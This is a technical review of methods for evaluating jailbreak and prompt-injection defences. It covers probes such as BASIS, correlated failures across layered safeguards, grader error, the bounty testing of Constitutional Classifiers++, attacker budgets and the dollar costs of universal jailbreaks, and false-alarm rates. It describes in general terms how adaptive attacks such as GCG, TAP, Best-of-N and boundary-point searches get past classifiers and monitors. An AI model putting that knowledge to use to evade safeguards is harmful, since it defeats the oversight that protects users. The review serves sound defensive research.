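Qin and colleagues designed BASIS, their prompt injection detector, to check both whether an attack is present and whether it will succeed. One probe estimates whether a text contains an injected instruction, and the other estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both scores are high. On a task that asked Qwen3 8B to classify the sentiment of a text, the first probe recognised attacks perfectly. But 322 of the 500 attacks failed with the plainest developer instructions, and all 500 failed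 with the most protective ones, so in the second case a detector could have caught every injection without preventing any harm.

Blocking an attack that would have failed does not reduce the number of successful attacks, and it does more harm in prompt injection than in misuse. An email containing injected instructions may belong to an honest user, who loses a legitimate answer when the system rejects it. A person whose failed jailbreak is blocked usually loses nothing that the provider wanted to give.

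The adaptive test of BASIS shows how misleading recall can be. In a mixture of 500 ordinary attacks on fairly protective instructions, the model obeyed 50, and BASIS missed three of those. Qin and colleagues then used the gradient-based attack GCG to make the model obey while lowering the score of the probe that predicts obedience. The model obeyed 45 of 50 attacks, and BASIS missed 12 of those. Recall on successful attacks fell from 94% to 73%, but the joint success rate, the share of all attempts that the model obeyed and BASIS missed, rose from 0.6% to 24%. It rose this much because the model obeyed nine times as often and BASIS missed more than four times as large a share of the successful attacks. With only 50 attempts, the exact 95% interval around 24% runs from about 13% to 38%.

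A probe can also block many attacks while adding little protection. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards, including two linear probes, on small open-weight models. On Llama 2 7B, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway. As a result, almost the same prompts succeeded with the probe as without it (a correlation of 0.965).

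### Why multiplying failure rates can mislead

Providers often justify several layers of defence by multiplying their failure rates. If a probe misses 10% of attacks and a second classifier misses 10%, the two together should miss 1%. This is correct only if their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by the probe makes a miss by the classifier neither more nor less likely. For two layers that see the same inputs and fail at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rate at which both fail is

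$$p_{12}=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. The same formula works if one of the layers is the model's own refusals. In the example with 100 attempts, multiplying 60% by 60% predicts 36 joint successes. The actual number was 25, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.46, so multiplication made the defence look worse than it was. If 50 attempts had succeeded, the correlation would have been about +0.58, and multiplication would have made it look better.

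A negative correlation can arise when the disguise that evades a detector also confuses the model. Anthropic's summary of its recent work on jailbreaks, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that some jailbreaking approaches cut a model's score on a set of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Other approaches lowered the score less, so a defender can't count on this effect. A positive correlation can arise when two layers learned from similar data, or when some requests are easier to get past every safeguard.

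In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the correlations among filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. One language model used as a filter missed 10.5% of them, and a set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But 5.2% got past a pair of language models that each missed 10.5%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected under independence. Some pairings of the rules with a language model had slightly negative correlations.

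Improving one layer may therefore add nothing to the whole. When Yang added extra patterns to the text-matching rules, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions sent to a human as misses. But the extra patterns caught nothing that any group of three language models had let through. These results come from ordinary test cases, and Yang warns that they do not describe an attacker who looks for actions that every filter misses.

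With such an attacker, each layer's failures depend on how the attacker searched. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three experiments that evaluators easily confuse: attacking each layer separately and recording which requests get through, showing every layer the same prompts and recording which layers fail together, and attacking the assembled system. A deployed defence faces the third kind of test, and the first two do not reliably predict its result.

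In tests on Vicuna 7B, a weakly protected model, attacking safeguards separately underestimated how often the whole defence failed. When six safeguards were attacked one at a time, all six failed on 47% of requests. When the six were attacked as one system, it failed on 57%. Two probes that were expected to fail together on 67% of requests failed on 75%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but randomness in the attack could explain much of it. Their attack succeeded on 74% of requests against the model with no safeguards, and the correlation between repeated runs was 0.62. By the formula above, two such runs would both succeed on about 67% of requests, which is also the rate predicted for the two probes. Requiring success in several separate searches therefore lowers the predicted rate even if the safeguards do nothing. Whichever explanation is right, the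 prediction was too optimistic, and attacking the assembled system avoids the problem.

Correlations between safeguards also change with the attacker. The strongest of the seven safeguards, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers, let through 3% of attacks that combined stock sentences. An attacker model that rewrote each request got 19% past it with about a thirtieth of the search effort. The other safeguards did better against the rewriting attack, so an evaluator who used only one of these attacks would have misjudged which safeguards compensate for each other.

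### What belongs in the success rate

The attack success rate should be the number of joint successes divided by the number of all harmful requests that the attacker attempted. In its adaptive test, BASIS let 15 of the 50 attacks through, and the model obeyed 12 of those, so Qin and colleagues report a rate of 24%. Dividing the same 12 by the number of attacks that the model obeyed would give 27%, and dividing by the number that BASIS let through would give 80%.

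The denominator of the success rate must include requests for which the search found no usable prompt and requests the model refused. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a probe on Llama 2 7B, their search found no prompt that evaded the probe for 48 of 100 requests. Dropping those 48 would have nearly doubled the reported success rate. These failures don't prove that the probe is strong on those requests, since the same attack had succeeded on only one of the 48 without a safeguard.

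An evaluator also has to state how many tries each request received. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published comparison in which one jailbreak had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first had 392 answers per request and needed only one to be harmful, whereas the second had a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

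$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98$$

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 plain requests 50 times, with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was graded as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader. Some of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering such a request is not a failure, so evaluators should check that requests are harmful before using them.

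Each layer's threshold, the order of the layers, the model's instructions and the exact version of each model should stay fixed from the start of the attack to the end of the count. Providers can change versions without warning. Yang requested one version of a language model to use as a filter, but the provider supplied a different one for 50 of 112 batches, and only the per-call records showed all of the substitutions.

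The rules must also say how to count an exchange that a layer refers to a human. One of Yang's language models referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. Counting referrals as catches instead of misses reversed five of the study's conclusions, always in favour of the filter that referred the most. Yang had no data on what reviewers would have decided. A provider that relies on account reviews should test the reviewers too, or report the result both with and without them. If the reviewers act only after the attacker has received the answer, the attempt still counts as a joint success, even if the provider then closes the account.

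### Deciding which answers are harmful

Automated graders of model answers vary widely in accuracy. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared such graders with the majority votes of people on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task found 97% of the harmful answers, and about 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose chat models found only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, though 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. The same attack could therefore appear to succeed often or rarely, depending on the grader.

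The effect on the success rate is easy to calculate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, $u$ the share of harmful answers that the grader recognises, and $v$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful. On average, the measured rate $r$ is

$$r=u\,\alpha+v\,(1-\alpha),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\frac{r-v}{u-v}$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail on 50% of requests. A grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. They therefore recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each system and each jailbreak.

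Grading errors matter most when a defence is good. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and the grader recognises 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rate would be 5.85%, and about 85% of the recorded successes would be harmless answers. When successes are this rare, people can and should check every recorded success by hand.

An attack that tries many answers and keeps the one the grader scores highest makes this worse. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 independent harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of inflation in practice. Human labellers reviewed 6,642 answers that one automated grader had marked as harmful, produced by five attacks on four models, and judged 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, other automated graders did on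 average only slightly better than a coin flip. This sample is harder to grade than a typical one, since it contains no answers that the first grader had marked as safe.

To correct for such errors, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. This removes false successes but does not add back the real successes that the grader missed. If a grader marks 20 of 100 answers as harmful and 90% of those verdicts are right, there are at least 18 real successes. If it also detects only 65% of harmful answers, the best estimate is about 28 (18 ÷ 0.65).

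Graders can make a defence look better than it is in other ways too. The one Alotaibi and Ahmed used refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, often ones that were harmful. Counting these refusals as failed attacks would have made the measured success rates 7 to 9 percentage points too low for most of the safeguards. In a separate check, one of the two researchers labelled 618 mostly difficult answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and called 494 of them harmful, compared with the grader's 402. One author's labels are weak evidence of how many answers were really harmful, but they do show that the grader called fewer of them harmful than an informed reader did.

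The definition of harm matters as much as the grader's accuracy. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work. That definition suits a study of refusals, but a provider worried about weapons needs to know whether the answer would help someone. Judging that requires a stricter standard and graders who know the subject.

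### Constitutional Classifiers++, tested as a complete system

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a large test of a complete defence that includes a probe. In the final system, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of ordinary traffic, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two raw scores:

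$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Cunningham and colleagues chose this design after comparing probes and classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier human attackers. They set every threshold on benign traffic, so that each system refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. The probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. Both results fit the argument about correlated failures, though the comparison used static attacks. Cunningham and colleagues also tuned the weights on the same exchanges they used to measure success, but equal weights did almost as well, so the tuning probably made little difference.

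In this comparison, the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the system flagged the exchange at any point, even near the end of the answer, when a user might already have read something harmful. They acknowledge that this may understate the attacks' success rate.

They then invited people to attack the whole system through Anthropic's API for cash rewards. Participants looked for universal jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight target questions. To grade the answers, the researchers listed the key information for each question, using answers from a model without safeguards. A language model scored each answer against the list, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on more than five of the eight questions, so it had to both get past the defences and draw out detailed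 answers.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and sent it about 198,000 queries. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The abstract of the conference version, published at ICLR 2026, gives the same 40-fold reduction in computation, 0.05% refusal rate and more than 1,700 hours of testing as the January version.

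Three earlier systems went through similar tests. The table adds exact 95% Poisson intervals, which assume that finds occur independently and at a constant rate per query.

| System | High-risk finds | Queries | Finds per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
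| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

For the system with two finds, the upper limit is the expected number of finds $\lambda$ at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)=0.025$$

The solution is $\lambda\approx 7.22$, or 32.0 per million queries. The lower limit is the value at which two or more finds would occur only 2.5% of the time, about 0.24, or 1.1 per million. For 13 finds, the same calculation gives expected numbers of 6.9 and 22.2. The resulting interval lies almost entirely inside the one for two finds.

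Anthropic writes that the classifier reading the whole exchange cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The measured rate did fall by 53%, but the two counts are too small to establish an improvement. The smaller test had 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so if the systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 finds would have had a 24.5% chance of falling in that test. The chance of two or fewer falling there, which is the one-sided p-value, is about 25%. The data are compatible with anything from a 95% reduction to a doubling of the rate.

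The final system had a single find, but its comparison with the oldest system is also inconclusive, at a one-sided p-value of about 0.15. Pooling the three newer systems gives eight finds in 993,000 queries and a p-value of about 0.045. This is some evidence that the newer designs are better, but it comes from a grouping chosen after seeing the results.

The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest. Someone who finds one jailbreak may quickly find a variation of it, so successes are not independent. The researchers also changed the test for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward and giving participants sample questions with their grading lists. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be better than the raw rates suggest. The query counts include only participants who had more than 5% of their queries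 refused, a rule meant to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. The denominator therefore depends partly on how strict each system was.

The result applies only to the combined defence, because participants never attacked the probe alone. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. The single find is consistent with that view, but a weak probe alongside a strong external classifier and a model that refuses well could produce the same result. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by replaying the attacks with each layer switched off in turn, then running a new search for attacks against each reduced system.

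According to a footnote to the results, experts outside the bounty programme broke the two-stage cascade. The five finds in 569,000 queries reflect only what the programme's participants achieved, and those participants might never have found what the outside experts did, even with more queries.

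## Stating and pricing the attacker's budget

Readers can't tell how strong a defence is from a 5% attack success rate unless they also know the attacker's budget. The attacker might have tried each request once and succeeded on 5% of them, or tried each request a thousand times and still failed on 95% of them. An attacker who kept trying for an afternoon would probably get much further against the first defence, because the second has already withstood that kind of persistence.

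### What a budget contains

A budget has at least five parts, and an attacker may run out of any one of them first.

| Part | What the evaluator should record |
|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Every answer the attacker requests from the protected system, including refusals and blocked answers |
| Computation | Processing for the attacker's own models, gradient searches and substitute detectors |
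| Expert hours | Time people spend designing the attack, writing its code and reading the results |
| Money | Charges for the target model, hired computers, paid labour and new accounts |
| Flagged attempts | Attempts that raise an alarm, and what the provider does about them |

An attacker can often use more of one resource to make up for having less of another. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, measured how far expertise can replace queries. They assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, and an experienced red-teamer chose 500 more by hand. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Against Grok 4.5, the share that was universal in at least one domain was 6.3% for the random combinations and 77%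 for the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. A budget that listed only queries would greatly understate the resources behind the expert's attacks.

### Developing an attack and reusing it

Finding an attack can cost far more than using it again. If development costs $D$, each later use costs $r$, and the attacker has $m$ requests, the average cost per request is

$$\frac{D}{m}+r$$

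Suppose a universal jailbreak costs 5,000 dollars to develop and 10 cents to use. An attacker with one request pays just over 5,000 dollars, but an attacker with 1,000 requests pays 5.10 dollars for each. An attacker who must run a new 50-dollar search for every request spends less in total up to about 100 requests, and increasingly more after that. Universal jailbreaks therefore matter most to attackers with many requests, and an evaluator should report the development cost $D$ and the cost per request $r$ separately.

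The person who pays to develop an attack may not be the person who uses it. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, everyone else pays only $r$. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks that rates these two costs separately. "Discoverability" measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and "ease of weaponization" measures how little skill and effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique that needs months of specialist work gets the lowest score for discoverability, and a public one gets the highest, so a leak can raise the severity rating even if the model stays the same. The scale's other two ratings cover how many tasks the jailbreak works on and how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system with similar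 elements (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### Repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for a jailbreak with 392 answers per request used a general formula. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one success is

$$P_n=1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% after one attempt, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. A defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can make 500 without consequences.

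The misuse figures in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, give the chance of a break within a stated budget of one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, the November 2026 figures were 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and every request equally hard, 100 attempts would raise these to 99.7% and 76%. Gemini's figure would then be less than a third higher than GPT's, instead of about four times as high.

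However, attempts are often not independent. A model that always gives its most likely answer will usually refuse a prompt on the hundredth attempt if it refused on the first. Requests also differ in difficulty. The table compares two invented defences with the same success rate on a single attempt.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance per attempt | One request in ten has a 10% chance, the others none |
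|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

When requests differ in this way, putting the average success rate into the formula overstates how many requests the attacker will eventually get through. An attacker that learns between attempts causes the opposite error. In Blandfort and Graham's test of a probe, GPT-5 succeeded much more often once it had received feedback, so a calculation from its first batch would have been too low. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker can achieve in 500 attempts should therefore run all 500 instead of extrapolating from fewer.

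### Success-budget curves and Fair ASR

A success-budget curve shows the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once within each budget. The curve can only rise or stay level as the budget grows. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test stopped too early to show what a more persistent attacker could do.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) drew such curves for 11 published jailbreak methods. Each method got the same number of target calls, where a call is one answer from the model under attack. Refusals, blocked replies and practice runs counted toward the total. The main test tried 200 harmful requests on each of five models, stopping work on a request at the first answer that a grading model judged harmful, or after 100 calls. The paper used calls as the common unit because every black-box attack needs them, providers restrict them and anyone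 can count them. Outsiders can't measure the computation inside a closed model, and two attacks that use equal computation may call the target very different numbers of times.

The budget changed which attack looked stronger. TAP uses a language model to grow and prune a tree of candidate prompts, while Best-of-N keeps making random changes to one prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100 calls.

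The Best-of-N results also show how badly the independence formula can fail. A 43.5% success rate after five calls implies about a 10.8% chance per call. If every request had that same chance, 100 calls per request would almost certainly have broken all 200. Eight requests remained unbroken, so some must have been much harder than others.

Attacks that use a fixed set of prompts gain nothing from more calls once they have tried every prompt, but they can do very well with few calls. One set of eight prompts averaged 90.7% across the five models, higher than all but one of the methods that had 100 calls.

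An attack can also use fewer target calls by making more calls to its own attacking model. In a second test, with at most 20 target calls per request, TAP called its attacking model about 50 times per request. A new attack by He and colleagues called its attacking model only seven times on average and succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 50% for TAP, the best of the older methods they tried on that model. Each curve therefore describes only one attack against one defence, so an evaluator should draw a curve for each attack and treat the highest point at each budget as the best available lower bound.

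*Fair ASR* did not test internal-state detectors. Its call counts leave out prompt length and the labour of writing prompts by hand, and it does not cover attacks spread over several messages. False successes also accumulate over repeated calls, so its curves may overstate attack success at high call counts.

### The cost ratio in TRACE

An evaluator can run the same attack with and without a detector and compare the two curves. The horizontal gap between them shows how much extra effort the detector forces on the attacker. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, reduce a similar comparison to one number. TRACE is a defence that trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading before it answers. If $\bar b$ is the average budget the attacker spends per request, including requests where the attack fails, and $\alpha$ is the success rate, then

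$$c=\frac{\bar b}{\alpha},\qquad \text{cost ratio}=\frac{c_{\text{with defence}}}{c_{\text{without defence}}}$$

For example, their test of a single-message attack on Llama 3.1 8B allowed the attacker up to ten attempts at each request. Without TRACE, the attacker averaged 3.5 attempts per request and succeeded on 90.8% of requests, or 3.5 ÷ 0.908 ≈ 3.9 attempts per success. With TRACE, the attacker averaged 8.0 attempts per request and succeeded on 38.3%, or about 20.9 attempts per success. The attacker therefore needed about 5.4 times as many attempts per success with TRACE (20.9 ÷ 3.9).

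The cost ratio can distinguish defences that allow similar attack success rates. Against one attack that escalates over several messages, two older defences cut the success rate from 74% to 28% and 26%. The second had a higher cost ratio, 3.7 compared with 2.0, because attackers had to use more messages against it.

In one special case, the limit on attempts makes no difference. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ and the attacker stops after $B$ attempts, then

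$$\bar b=\frac{1-(1-p)^B}{p},\qquad \alpha=1-(1-p)^B,\qquad c=\frac{1}{p}$$

With real requests, the limit does matter because a higher one lets the attacker waste more attempts on requests that will never work. The evaluator should therefore state the limit along with the ratio.

Across seven multi-message attacks, TRACE's cost ratio ranged from 3.1 to 122. The highest ratio is based on only two successes in 120 requests. The exact 95% interval for that success rate is 0.2% to 5.9%, so even if every other figure were known precisely, the ratio could be anywhere from about 35 to 1,000. With no successes, it would be infinite. An attack can also have a high ratio and still cost little, if it was very cheap to begin with. TRACE reasons over text and contains no probe. Nobody adapted the attacks to it, so these ratios may be lower against an attacker who knows how it works.

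### The price of a reusable jailbreak

Timm and colleagues estimate an absolute cost in dollars. They imagine an attacker who works through combinations of techniques in random order. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise extends the test to 103 requests to confirm that it is universal. The expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak is

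$$C=k\,\bigl[8+s\,(103-8)\bigr]\cdot\frac{N}{W}\cdot R$$

Here $k$ is the price of one attempt, $s$ is the share of combinations that pass the first screen, $N$ is the number of combinations, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both stages. $R$ corrects for near-duplicates. It is 1 when the working combinations are all distinct and higher when they overlap, because ten versions of one trick expose a single weakness, which is harder to find than one of ten unrelated weaknesses.

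Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 5% of combinations pass the screen, 10 in 1,000 are universal, and $R$ is 2. Each combination then takes an average of 12.75 attempts, which cost 25.5 cents, and the attacker expects to try 100 combinations. The total is 25.50 dollars, or 51 dollars after the correction. Without the screen, it would be 412 dollars.

In the four domains where random search broke Grok 4.5, the estimated cost ranges from $102 to $206. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranges from $307 to $581. The search found no universal jailbreak for either model in biology, and none in any domain for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

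FAR.AI also publishes a simpler figure, its total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which is 58 dollars for Grok and 278 for Gemini. The weakest domain can differ between the two measures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, calls cybersecurity Grok's weakest domain, at 24 dollars, but the fuller estimate for cybersecurity is 206 dollars, the highest of the four. The summary also describes 58 dollars as enough for an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report does not support that, because its count includes jailbreaks that are universal in only one domain, and FAR.AI found none for Grok in biology.

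Timm and colleagues use the formula for repeated attempts to give a lower bound of about 14,200 dollars for models and domains where the search found nothing. If a share $p$ of all combinations were universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. An attacker who draws from the same pool would then expect to try at least 333 combinations. The bound is the same for all these models and domains, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any particular safeguard. An attacker who picks combinations skilfully, or adapts them to the target, might pay much less.

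Grading errors probably make the safeguards look stronger than they are. In a check against human labels, the automated graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. In biology the graders missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even a combination that always worked would score about 67% on average and fall below the threshold. The lack of finds in biology is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, although the error rate may be lower for the clearest successes, since the same procedure found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

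The report also sets a minimal standard for providers, under which no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks should reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already provide. Because the standard covers only static attacks, a model may meet it and still be insecure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because searching for them across so many combinations and requests would have required too many resources.

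### Flags as a cost

A query may cost a fraction of a cent, but a flag can cost the attacker an account. Suppose each attempt is a joint success with probability $p$, raises a flag with probability $f$, and otherwise achieves nothing. Leaving aside the attempts that achieve nothing, each remaining one is a flag with probability $f/(p+f)$. If the provider closes the account after $m$ flags, the chance that the attacker succeeds first is

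$$1-\left(\frac{f}{p+f}\right)^m$$

With $p$ at 1%, $f$ at 50% and a limit of five flags, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%. With 500 unrestricted attempts, it would be 99%. A stealthier attack that raises flags on 5% of attempts would have a 60% chance under the same limit, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed. The attacker can also open new accounts. If the provider doesn't link them, the first attack would need about 11 accounts on average to succeed.

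A detector can be useful even if it misses many attempts, as long as the provider acts on the flags it raises. Evaluators should report how many flags the attacker triggered before the first success, and whether closing the attacker's accounts would have ended the search for a working attack. They should also say where the attacker developed the attack, because work on a private copy of the model triggers no flags.

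*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2026, describes an automated attack that beat leading companies' classifiers while learning only whether they blocked each attempt. The attack raised many flags. According to a footnote in AISI's shorter account, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the test accounts were exempt from bans, and a provider would probably have banned an ordinary account. The result is strong evidence that judging one exchange at a time is not enough, but it does not show that an ordinary customer could have completed the search. AISI recommends that providers also look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges.

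### Unlimited and realistic budgets

Researchers disagree about how many resources a test should give an attacker. Nasr et al. gave their automated attacks ample computing power. He et al. argue that assuming unlimited calls misrepresents real attacks on hosted models, where repeated attempts run into usage limits and account bans. The AISI attack illustrates both positions. It exposed a real weakness, but it took months of research, and UK AISI notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and fewer queries. Anthropic could fairly say that an attacker like AISI was outside its threat model.

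A test with a very large budget checks whether any permitted attack works, so it gives a better lower bound on the worst-case success rate $W(t)$. A test with a realistic budget estimates what a particular attacker could achieve before running out of money, time or accounts. A provider needs the realistic test to decide whether a detector is good enough for next month's release, and the large-budget test if it plans to rely on the detector for years.

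The weight a high attack cost deserves depends largely on how long that cost will last. Publishing an attack can reduce other attackers' development costs to almost nothing, and agents like those in *Claudini* can do some of the expert's work. But if an attacker with an unlimited budget breaks every available detector, the test can't help a provider choose between one that costs $100 to beat and one that costs $100,000.

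An evaluator can partly answer both questions with one large test by recording how many calls each success took and calculating the success rate at smaller budgets. But the best attack for a large budget may do poorly on a small one. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a test that used only Best-of-N would have understated the risk at five calls. The evaluator therefore also needs some attacks tuned for small budgets. A small test cannot replace the large one, because results from 20 calls don't show whether the success rate will level off or keep climbing.

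## Measuring false alarms on benign traffic

A provider can make almost any attack harder by lowering the detector's threshold, but the detector will then flag more harmless requests. Measuring these false alarms requires different data from measuring attacks. The evaluator needs a large sample of ordinary users' requests and has to consider how rare misuse is among them.

### Rare misuse means mostly false alarms

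Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 harmful exchanges and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewers who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to find the 90 harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's final system on production traffic. If the detector's false-positive rate were also 0.05%, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and 15% of all its alarms would be real.

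If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful (the base rate), $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

When the misuse rate $\pi$ is tiny, the false-positive rate $F$ matters much more than recall $R$. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% adds ten true alarms, while halving the 1% false-positive rate removes about 5,000 false ones. An adaptive attack lowers precision because it removes true alarms and leaves the false ones. If recall fell to 25% at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, reviewers would find 25 real cases among about 525 alarms.

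Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson also compared published results for existing systems, and several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

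Axelsson also considered how false alarms affect the people who answer them. No experiments on this existed for computer security, but research on the operators of power stations and paper mills suggested that most people have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. According to old security lore, the best time to attack an alarm system is during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. A misuse detector that sends reviewers mostly harmless exchanges gives attackers a similar advantage.

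The false alarm rate a provider can accept depends on what happens after a flag. In a cascade, a flag from the first detector triggers only some extra computation, so that detector can flag far more traffic than one that blocks answers. An evaluator should also state whether a rate applies to messages, exchanges or whole conversations. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges and its errors are independent, about 18% of harmless 20-exchange conversations will contain at least one false alarm.

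### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A provider that can accept only a few false alarms needs to know the detector's recall at a low false-alarm rate. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that privacy research should report this figure. A membership inference attack guesses whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It scores each record and applies a threshold to the score, as a misuse detector does with traffic.

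Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that predict whether a person's data was used to train a model. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and is no better than chance for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy. AUROC can hide the same difference. They also tested a simple attack that was 60% accurate but identified no members of the training set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They recommend reporting recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, along with the whole curve on a logarithmic scale so that readers can see the low rates.

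Recall at a low false-positive rate is still an average over attacks. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), a defence that completely exposes one person's record can pass a test that averages over all records, because one record barely changes the average. Similarly, a misuse detector with 90% recall over ten equally common kinds of jailbreak may catch nine kinds every time and never catch the tenth, which is the one an attacker will use. Evaluators should therefore report recall separately for each kind of attack.

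### Setting a threshold from benign scores

For a target false-positive rate of $\alpha$, one common rule is to sort the scores of the $n$ calibration prompts from lowest to highest and take the one in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 prompts and a target of 1%, $k$ is 199, so the threshold is the second-highest score. The result rests on the top two prompts, and a different sample of 200 could easily contain two quite different ones.

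If future traffic comes from the same source as the calibration set, calibrating on 200 prompts will give a true false-positive rate between about 0.1% and 2.8% in 95% of calibrations. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

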